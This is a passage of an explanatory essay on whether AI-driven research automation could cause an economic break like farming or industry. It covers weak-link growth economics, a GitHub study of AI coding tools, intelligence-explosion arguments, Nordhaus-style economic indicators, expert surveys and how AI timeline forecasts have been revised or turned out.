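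Two past breaks are too few to give a probability of another. Two in about 10,000 years is one every 5,000 years, and if breaks arrive at random at that rate, the chance of another in the next century is about 2%. But if a break arrives on average after eight doublings of output, as Hanson's periods suggest, the chance is about 50%, because a century contains between five and seven doublings at recent rates.

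The choice between these figures depends on what causes the breaks. Counting in doublings makes sense if larger economies produce the ideas that start a new period. If the breaks depended on rare accidents, it makes sense to count in years. History offers only two cases, too few to show which is right. But growth of a few percent a year is not a law of nature, since it began only about two centuries ago.

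## How quickly faster AI progress could change the economy

An explosion in AI capability would happen mostly inside data centres. It would break with economic history, as farming and industry did, only if it also changed how fast people make things. That would take factories, energy and willing customers as well as better AI. Even the GovAI paper, which takes an intelligence explosion seriously, accepts that superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because companies would still have to run experiments, set up supply chains for specialised materials and comply with regulations.

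### The weak-link argument

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2018) argues that growth may depend mostly on whatever is "essential and yet hard to improve". It builds on the economist William Baumol's 1967 observation that industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming, often shrink as a share of the economy while slower ones grow. As food gets cheaper, people spend more of their income on services such as childcare, which takes about as much labour as ever. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* cites research by Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson, who found that uneven innovation across industries has slowed overall productivity growth in the United States.

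The same thing can happen inside a company when its tasks complement one another, so that doing more of one helps little without more of the others. Suppose a product takes 100 hours of work to develop, and AI speeds up 80 of those hours tenfold. Those 80 hours shrink to 8 while the other 20 stay the same, so each product takes 28 hours and the company can develop about 3.6 times as many. Even if AI did its part instantly, each product would still take 20 hours, so output could rise at most fivefold.

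| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Output if that part is ten times as fast | Output if that part is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 20 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |
| 100% | 10 times | no limit |

Most of the potential gain comes from the last few percent of the work. The figures in the table also depend on staff being able to move freely between tasks. If different people do the slow 20% and are already busy, output does not rise until the company retrains or hires someone.

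Charles Jones has applied this reasoning to software, which makes up about 2% of the US economy. If the rest of the economy stayed the same, infinite software would make the country only about 2% richer. But AI companies hope their software will automate much of the rest.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) tried to use the history of automation to estimate how much weak links limit growth. They found that machines' productivity at individual tasks has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. Moving another 10% of the economy's work from people to machines would therefore add roughly 0.3 points to annual growth at first, and less later, because the automated work gets cheaper and shrinks as a share of the economy. A Markus' Academy summary of their talk, *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), reports that automation accounts for about half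 of past growth.

Their forecasts depend heavily on how fast they assume automation will happen. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, quotes figures from the paper in which output is 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable after 2100. In the fastest scenario, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). The blogger expects at least 30% by then, mainly because he thinks automation will come sooner. Weak links alone therefore do not rule out very fast growth, but they make it depend on how soon AI can do nearly everything.

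### Writing software and releasing it

Software development offers an unusually direct test, because developers leave a public record of each stage of their work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub between 2022 and 2026. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. The table shows developers' activity after they had adopted all three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

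| Stage | Activity compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code written | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved bundles of related changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. The elasticity measures how easily one input can replace another, and a value below 1 means the inputs are complements. At 0.25, in a stage where code and human review matter equally, doubling the code alone raises output by 21%, and no amount of code raises it by more than 26%.

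The benefit shrank again once the software reached the public. Most of the four app marketplaces studied had more new apps, but judging by ratings and download counts, people in none of them spent more time with new apps or downloaded more of them in the first three months. Either the extra apps were poor or people had not found them yet.

An advocate of rapid change can reply that AI may next take over reviewing code and preparing releases, since these are also mental work. The data partly support this, since the effect on releases grew from 10% with autocomplete alone to 30% with all three tools. But customers would still have a limited number of hours in the day to use apps. The study also leaves out software that companies write for themselves, including the code AI companies use to train models, so it is better evidence about the wider economy than about AI research.

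### A century in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by MacAskill and Moorhouse, makes the most detailed argument for a break. They argue that AI will probably drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade, starting soon after AI systems can collectively match human researchers. They use the same kind of equation as the growth models of AI research but apply it to all technology, where the difficulty of finding new ideas has risen much faster than in AI research. They calculate that total research effort would have to grow about 600-fold to produce a century of progress in a decade.

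That sounds impossible with human researchers, whose number grows by about 4% a year. But in the conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold every year, or about ten million-fold in a decade. The equation then gives more than 300 years of progress.

This calculation treats research as pure thought. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that about 30% of research spending goes on equipment and other non-labour inputs, so they require another tenfold increase in thinking. Ten million-fold growth is still far more than enough. But their formula lets thinking replace equipment fairly easily. If research works like the company in the earlier example, making 70% of it instant multiplies research effort by at most 3.3. After allowing for duplicated work, progress would be about 2.5 times as fast, and a century of progress would take about 40 years. Reaching the 600-fold increase would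 then require nearly 200 times as much equipment and experimental capacity, however much thinking AI did.

They have three replies:

- Progress can average out across fields. Mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology could race ahead while particle physics stood still.
- AI systems could put the equivalent of millions of years of thought into choosing the best experiments and analysing the results.
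- Companies would have strong reasons to build more laboratories, and eventually robots to run them.

The reply about better experiments is the most persuasive, because better experiments let scientists learn more from the equipment they already have. Baumol's observation is a problem for the reply about averages, and the paper concedes in a footnote that fast-improving industries can shrink. Another footnote describes an alternative model, suggested by the economist Phil Trammell, in which extra researchers gradually run out of useful work to do in parallel. The paper says that on this model the case for a century in a decade "no longer seems clear".

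MacAskill and Moorhouse also ask what such a decade would be like for people, whose thinking would not speed up. If the events of 1925–2025 had happened ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Even if the economy grew more slowly than they expect, governments could still have far too little time to respond.

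### Factories that build factories

Building laboratories 200 times over would require something like what MacAskill and Moorhouse call an industrial explosion. If AI and robots could do almost all physical work, factories could make the parts for more factories, and industry could keep doubling without more people.

One estimate of how quickly automated factories could multiply is based on current building times. New power plants and high-tech factories take one to three years to build, and Tesla built its Shanghai factory in ten months. If automated factories could copy themselves in two years and spent three-quarters of their capacity doing so, their number would double about every two and a half years.

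A calculation about robots suggests faster economic change. A robot that replaces a worker paid $50,000 a year could do about $250,000 worth of work a year, because it works roughly five times as many hours. At a price of $100,000 and running costs of $25,000 a year, it would pay for itself in less than six months. But the calculation uses today's wages, which would fall for such work once robots were common, and it assumes the robot is as capable as the worker. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the dexterity of today's general-purpose robots to that of an extremely drunk person.

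Energy and materials leave a lot of room for growth. Sunlight falling on less than 2% of the oceans could supply a hundred times the energy people use now. The solar panels would need about 20 billion tons of copper, three times the 6.6 billion tons in known and estimated deposits, so miners would have to extract it from much poorer rock or engineers find a substitute. Permits could also delay construction, but MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that if a single country waived them, it would soon have most of the world's industry, which gives every other country a reason to do the same.

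Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu were more cautious in their 2023 review, *Explosive growth from AI automation*. They asked whether AI could make the world economy grow about ten times as fast as it does now. Their main argument that it could was that AI could restore the feedback loop between output and the number of workers. They considered nine objections, including regulation, bottlenecks in production and slow automation, and found most of them unlikely to be decisive. They concluded that explosive growth was plausible if AI could replace human labour broadly, but that nobody should be highly confident of it, partly because it was unclear how much regulation and physical bottlenecks would slow growth.

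### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set out the opposing view in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish between improvements in AI, the development of useful products, and people's adoption of those products. They argue that adoption is slow because organisations have to change how they work, and that better models do little to speed up those changes.

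Electricity is the standard precedent. As the economic historian Paul David described in 1990, commercial power stations opened in the early 1880s, but electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and only about half around 1920. At first, factory owners replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the old shafts and belts. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and redesigned the building around the flow of materials. Manufacturing productivity surged in the 1920s, about four decades after the first power stations opened.

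AI has an easier start, because it runs on computers that companies already own and could help plan the reorganisation. People have also been quick to try it. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* reports that about 36% of people were using it by late 2025. But only 13% of working-age adults used it every day, and workers used it in just 5.7% of working hours by mid-2025. Making those hours twice as productive would raise total output by about 6%. Use has probably grown since then, but the figures show that many more people can try a technology than rely on it.

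In a July 2026 keynote, published by AI as Normal Technology as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan said that the framework holds unless a discontinuity occurs, for example through recursive self-improvement. He added that no milestone inside a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. His view is therefore compatible with an intelligence explosion whose economic effects take time. He disagrees with MacAskill and Moorhouse mostly about whether AI would speed up adoption and construction as well as research.

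### Would steady progress be just as disruptive?

The economist Noah Smith, who writes Noahpinion, argued in November 2026 that the debate over an intelligence explosion matters less than it seems. He points out that nobody counts AI's leap in mathematics over the past three years as an explosion. He expects AI to become superhuman in most fields within relatively few years even at the current steady pace. He also doubts that slowing AI progress would help much, since at half speed an explosion due in 2028 might come in 2030.

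Smith argues that technologies tend to have little effect until they pass a threshold of usefulness, after which productivity in that use rises quickly and then stops rising. He cites research on electrification and computer-controlled machines. This pattern helps explain why electricity took so long to affect the whole economy, since individual factories gained quickly but converted at different times.

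To see how much the speed of AI progress matters on this account, suppose there are 20 industries and AI becomes good enough for one more of them each year. If AI progress were ten times as fast, AI would be good enough for all 20 within two years instead of 20. Each industry would then need time to reorganise.

| Time each industry needs to reorganise | Whole change at a steady pace | Whole change with AI progress ten times as fast |
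|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 30 years | 12 years |
| 1 year | 21 years | 3 years |

Tenfold faster AI progress makes the whole change only 2.5 times as fast if reorganisation is slow, which supports Smith, but seven times as fast if reorganisation is quick. In both rows, faster progress makes all 20 industries reorganise at nearly the same time, so workers who lose a job in one have few stable industries to move to.

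Smith's earlier writing suggests that reorganisation is slow. In July, he observed in *What will more intelligence actually do for us?* that machines had already become smarter than people in many ways, yet employment and daily life had barely changed. So far, this counts against the claim that steady progress is highly disruptive.

The distinction between steady progress and an explosion matters more for safety, because it decides which policies could work. Smith accepts that slowing down might give safety research time to catch up if progress is steady, but says an explosion would leave that research behind. Weak links may also delay AI's benefits more than its harms. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that an attacker only has to break one link in a chain, for instance by hacking the financial system. GovAI's paper similarly contrasts viruses, which spread by themselves,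 with vaccines, which someone has to manufacture and give to each person.

### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), William Nordhaus, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, looked for signs of a break in economic data. He defined an economic singularity as growth of more than 20% a year. In his model, this happens if computers and software can replace other inputs easily enough that the elasticity of substitution is above 1. Machines then account for a growing share of all income, and growth speeds up as they do more of the work of producing more machines. Even so, with an elasticity of 1.25 and information technology improving by 10% a year, growth rises sharply only after about 70 years.

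He ran six tests on data that mostly ended between 2012 and 2015.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Result |
|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | Unclear, elasticity close to 1 |
| Productivity growth is rising | No |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Yes, but about a century from the critical level |
| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | No |
| Information technology's share of capital is rising | Yes, but more than a century away |
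| Official figures are missing rapid productivity growth | No |

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. A commenter in *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepted part of his argument as evidence against an early singularity but doubted details of the model, including its slow growth of physical capital. Nordhaus's tests are better at detecting a gradual shift than a sudden one. If AI sets off a feedback loop only after reaching some level of ability, economic data from before that point could look ordinary.

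The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updates Nordhaus's tests with 12 indicators, some based on three of his tests and the rest new. On 1 July 2026, it rated two indicators as strong evidence of a transformation, four as mild and six as neutral, and found "no decisive evidence" overall. An indicator counts as mild or strong if it falls in the top fifth of the range predicted from its history, so two or three of the 12 would qualify by chance alone.

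Six is more than that, but several of the indicators measure similar things. The two strong ones, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in companies' assets, were already rising before the AI boom. The tracker compares current values with 2010 levels and deliberately counts a continuing trend as evidence. These ratings therefore show a long shift towards capital and software, not a recent change of pace.

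### Which figures would move first

Investment should rise early, because companies have to build data centres before earning anything from them. The five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on capital projects in 2025 and expected to spend about twice that in 2026, according to Wachter and Wachter's *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*. They calculate that spending on this scale makes sense if companies anticipate a possible boom that would raise productivity in the AI sector about 2.7-fold. The spending shows only what the companies expect, and they could be wrong.

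Interest rates can also react in advance. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them higher rates. Productivity and output should rise later, once AI does a large amount of useful work. The order in the table is approximate.

| Figure | Why a break would raise it | What else could raise it | Stanford's rating, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI investment | Companies build before they earn | Overconfidence | Not rated |
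| Interest rates after inflation | People save less and capital earns more | Government borrowing | Mild |
| Electricity generation | Data centres and factories need power | Hot weather, electric cars | Mild |
| Capital's share of income | Machines replace workers | Higher profit margins | Strong, but an old trend |
| Capital's share of the value of electronics | Machines build machines with little labour | Higher profit margins | Neutral |
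| Labour productivity growth | Each hour of work yields more | Job cuts | Neutral |
| Output growth | The economy produces more | Recovery from a recession | Neutral |

Productivity figures are easy to misread. In February 2026, Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, said that an AI-driven lift-off had begun after US productivity growth doubled in 2025 (Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). Five months later, his lab's tracker showed no break in productivity growth. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* argues that the recent gains resemble those of 2009, when companies cut jobs faster than output fell. In the late 1990s boom, by contrast, output growth rose from about 3% a year to 5%.

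A rise in both productivity and output would be much better evidence of a break than a rise in either alone. The most specific sign of an industrial explosion would be the electronics figure, because factories can't multiply without people until machines do nearly all the work in their supply chains. In July, the electronics figure was flat or falling slightly.

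## Surveys and forecasts

Nobody has seen an intelligence explosion, so no expert has a record of predicting one correctly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) makes the same point about forecasts of human-level AI. Expert opinion depends heavily on who is asked, but it can still be informative, because researchers know which methods are working and often hear of results before publication.

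On the related subject of AI risk, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who came to a Harvard event typically put the chance of human extinction or a similar catastrophe at around 50%. The median answer from AI researchers in 2023 was 5%. The two questions were worded slightly differently and asked more than two years apart, but much of the gap probably comes from the kind of person who chooses to attend such an event.

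### Interviews with 25 researchers

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews held in August and September 2025 with 25 of the 182 people invited. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left one, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. The team found them by searching for papers on subjects such as the intelligence explosion, and through conference workshops, contacts and recommendations. This is a sensible way to find people with considered views, but it gives a poor estimate of how common those views are.

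Twenty of the 25 researchers interviewed named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could achieve recursive self-improvement. But 16 raised technical doubts about explosive growth. Compute came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in five. Many of the researchers therefore saw automated AI research as a serious risk without being sure that it would lead to explosive growth.

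Fifteen respondents distinguished between coming up with good research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested a year later largely fit that expectation. They did the engineering well but chose poor experiments.

Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through steady improvements, while academics more often saw major obstacles that would require conceptual breakthroughs. Exceptions included a professor who saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student and a company researcher who expected gradual change that everyone could observe.

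Both groups had explanations for the divide. Company staff said that their leaders encouraged them to discuss the subject, and that they had watched earlier objections fail one after another. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, in which someone who raised the idea risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Some participants noted that believers tend to leave universities for AI companies, and that those companies have reasons to exaggerate their progress to investors. The interviews can't show whether company researchers are more confident because they know more or because the companies attract people who were already confident.

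Of the 20 participants who gave a clear view, half expected companies to reserve AI that can do AI research for internal use, and only four expected a public release. If the first group is right, outside forecasters will increasingly be working from old information. METR found that Anthropic's unreleased models were well ahead of its public ones, which fits the first group's expectation.

### AI Impacts' surveys

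AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has surveyed researchers who recently published at leading AI conferences. One question describes the argument for an intelligence explosion. According to this argument, if AI systems do nearly all research and development, better AI will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI, and this loop could make progress more than ten times as fast within five years. Respondents then say how likely the argument is to be broadly correct.

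AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) collected 738 responses between June and August of that year. The median answer to its question about an intelligence explosion was "about even chance". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the same median from an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, though each question went to only some of them. The question combines several claims, so a respondent who answered "unlikely" might accept the feedback loop and reject only the five-year limit.

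In a second question, respondents suppose that machines can already do every task better and more cheaply than people, then estimate the chance that technological progress speeds up dramatically, for example tenfold. In the first round, in 2016, the median answer was 20% for a speed-up within two years of that point. In 2022, the median for a speed-up within thirty years was 80%.

The latest round came out in September 2026, but AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024, before most of the progress described in earlier sections. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them. These researchers gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. That date was 2061 in the 2016 round, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. The sample probably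 contains too few researchers from the leading companies, which now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts draws on. The interview study has roughly the opposite problem, since it sought out people who work on the subject.

The dates reported from AI timeline surveys are less exact than they look. Respondents give three pairs of a year and a probability, and an analyst has to fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that both steps require judgement. The date from the 2022 round appears as 2059 in some accounts and 2060 in others.

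### Different dates for different events

Published forecasts of advanced AI range from 2026 to the end of the century, but they are not all about the same event. Some of the best-known come from these groups:

- The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of experts, along with "superforecasters", people with excellent records on other questions. Its figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.
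- Metaculus is a website that combines predictions from its users.
- The AI Futures Project wrote the AI 2027 scenario. Its newest forecasts are in a post by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), *Q3.5 Timelines Update*.

The table also includes OpenAI's target for an automated researcher and a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, from Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*.

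| Forecaster | What has to happen | Forecast | Made in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | AI is "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" | 2026 or 2027 | January 2025 |
| Lifland and colleagues | A company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027 | November 2026 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 | November 2026 |
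| OpenAI | It has an automated AI researcher | March 2028 (a target) | October 2025 |
| Metaculus | One system passes several tests, including a conversation test and a mathematics exam | August 2028 | July 2026 |
| Metaculus | One system passes harder tests, including assembling a model car | October 2032 | July 2026 |
| AI Impacts' respondents | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 | December 2024 |
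| Forecasting Research Institute superforecasters | AI beats 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if before 2100 | Spring 2026 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts | The same | 2050, if before 2100 | Spring 2026 |
| AI Impacts' respondents | Machines can fully automate every occupation | 2098 | December 2024 |

AI Impacts' two dates show how much the wording matters. If machines did every task better and more cheaply than people, they should also be able to do every job, because jobs consist of tasks. Yet the date for jobs is 56 years later, a much larger gap than the 15 years between AI Impacts' earlier date and the AI Futures Project's 2027. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts does not know why its two dates are so far apart.

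Forecasts also differ in whether they predict when AI will be able to do a job or when it will actually be doing it. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives even odds that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034. He also gives even odds that it will actually be doing half of them less than ten years after reaching that point. Two people who agree about the technology could therefore publish dates a decade apart.

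Headlines can also leave out the conditions attached to a forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts give their event an 80% chance of happening before 2100, with a median date of 2050 if it does, which implies only about a 40% chance by 2050. The institute also asks members to predict what most of the panel will agree has happened, which is slightly different from predicting the event itself. A critic's post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's …* (2025), objected that the institute had reported guesses about the panel's future answers as ordinary probabilities. The institute changed the wording of its report.

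Different definitions do not fully explain why forecasts differ. The institute also asked when an AI system would complete software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, with 80% success on METR's test. Even on this precise question, the median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037.

The experts' answer implies that progress will slow markedly. When the survey began in April 2026, the best 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours, so reaching eight hours takes about 2.4 doublings. That would take ten months at the recent pace of one doubling every four months, and 17 months at the older pace of one every seven. If it takes until 2030, each doubling takes more than a year and a half. The experts may have expected shortages of compute or data, but someone who accepts their date should have a reason to expect the slowdown.

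The term "recursive self-improvement" causes similar confusion. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers when AI would be capable of it. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 26% said it already was, while 35% thought it was between three and 25 years away. Some may disagree about the facts, but others probably disagree only about how much human work the term allows.

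### Revisions after METR's assessment

The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. When it published AI 2027 in April 2025, its director Daniel Kokotajlo had already moved his median date for the intelligence explosion from 2027 to 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. In December 2025, its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its earlier model. A major reason was that the group now expected AI to speed up research less before it could do all the coding. By April 2026, progress had been faster than the group expected, and Kokotajlo moved his median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). The August update, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), changed little.

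Then METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. Eli Lifland and colleagues calculated that progress was about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Even in the most aggressive version of their August model, the chance of such a speed-up by November had been less than 4%. The group had pushed its forecasts later partly because it expected only a small early speed-up, which METR's evidence contradicted. Lifland moved his median forecast for an AI that outperforms the best human researchers from about 2030 to 2027.

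The group supported the new date with several calculations. It extended recent trends in AI's research judgement, Anthropic's automation figures and staff reports of productivity, which gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. It also kept only the runs of its own model that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, and these gave a median of February 2027. The calculations share much of their evidence, most of it from one company, so their apparent agreement is weaker support than agreement between independent results. The February 2027 estimate also relies on the few runs that happened to be right about November, from a model that had been wrong overall. Naam adds that forecasts of this kind have predicted much faster progress than has been measured on real research tasks.

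Other people revised their views too. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi says that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano now expects very rapid progress very soon. Thezvi himself puts the chance of a fully automated AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and thinks some people are overreacting. All these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development. The Metaculus and Forecasting Research Institute figures in the table predate METR's assessment, so they cannot show whether it persuaded a wider group.

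### How older forecasts turned out

Some forecast dates have already passed. Good's ultraintelligent machine did not arrive in the 20th century. The 1960 curve projected that world population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) observed that the population was still finite a month before that date, and it has remained finite since.

Vinge's forecast range of 2005 to 2030 has not ended. He also predicted that people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence by 2023. That prediction is hard to judge because nobody knows whether the computers of 2023 would have been powerful enough with better software.

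Kurzweil's supporters often say that 86% of his predictions have come true. The figure comes from Kurzweil's own 2010 review of 147 predictions, mostly for 2009. He judged 115 "entirely correct" and 12 "essentially correct", which together make 86%. He called 17 partially correct and three wrong. His grading was sometimes generous. When critics pointed out that no supercomputer had reached the speed he had predicted for 2009, he replied that Google's computers, taken together, amounted to one.

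Independent graders gave Kurzweil much lower marks than he gave himself. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked volunteers to judge Kurzweil's predictions for 2009, and they rated only about four in ten as true or weakly true. That is a respectable score for detailed predictions made a decade ahead, but less than half of what Kurzweil claimed. When Armstrong did the same for the 2019 predictions, the share fell to about a quarter, and volunteers rated roughly half as plainly false. Kurzweil's best-known forecasts, human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity by 2045, are still open. The first looked extreme in 1999 but is now close to the middle of the range in the table.

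AI executives have also made predictions that were too early. Gizmodo reports that Elon Musk predicted in late 2024 that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025. On most readings he was wrong, since the best model METR had tested by then had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person about five hours.

Researchers' recent forecasts have more often been too slow, especially in mathematics. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, they expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026) notes that an AI-generated solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, was public by September 2026, about three years after the survey. In November, thezvi's *AI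 #196* reported that Claude and Levent Alpöge had proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, in a form that a computer can check line by line.

If these proofs are correct, the researchers' date was more than two decades too late. This gives only limited reason to suspect that their dates for other milestones are also too late, because mathematics suits AI training unusually well, since computers can check the answers. The researchers' dates for jobs that involve physical work or dealing with people may be more accurate.

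### Does the singularity resemble a prophecy?

Critics have long compared belief in the singularity to religion. In 2008, the science journalist John Horgan called the singularity a religious vision rather than a scientific one, and quoted the novelist Ken MacLeod's phrase "the rapture for nerds". The scholar of religion Robert Geraci developed the comparison in his 2010 book *Apocalyptic AI*. He argued that some AI advocates, like Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writers, expect a transformed world to replace this flawed one soon and free people from the limits of their bodies. Kurzweil's hope that people will merge with machines and extend their lives indefinitely fits this description well.

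Advocates reply that an idea's resemblance to a myth has no bearing on whether it is true. People told stories about flying long before there were aeroplanes, and nuclear weapons work even though they recall ancient visions of the world ending in fire. The reply is correct on this point, since the resemblance makes Good's argument and METR's measurements neither stronger nor weaker.

The comparison does weaken belief in a coming transformation as evidence that it will happen, because people may be drawn to such stories whether or not they are true. This applies to surveys and to the confidence of people who joined AI companies because they already believed. But the comparison also discourages belief, as the academics who feared ridicule showed, so it is unclear whether expert opinion overall is biased toward belief or against it.

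The charge is more useful when applied to how forecasters behave when they are wrong. Believers in a failed prophecy often reinterpret it as having come true, and Kurzweil's defence of his supercomputer prediction comes uncomfortably close to this. Vinge, by contrast, said which years would surprise him and described how he might be wrong. The AI Futures Project publishes its definitions and probabilities, and admitted in November that its model had failed. Anyone can check its new dates by the end of 2028.
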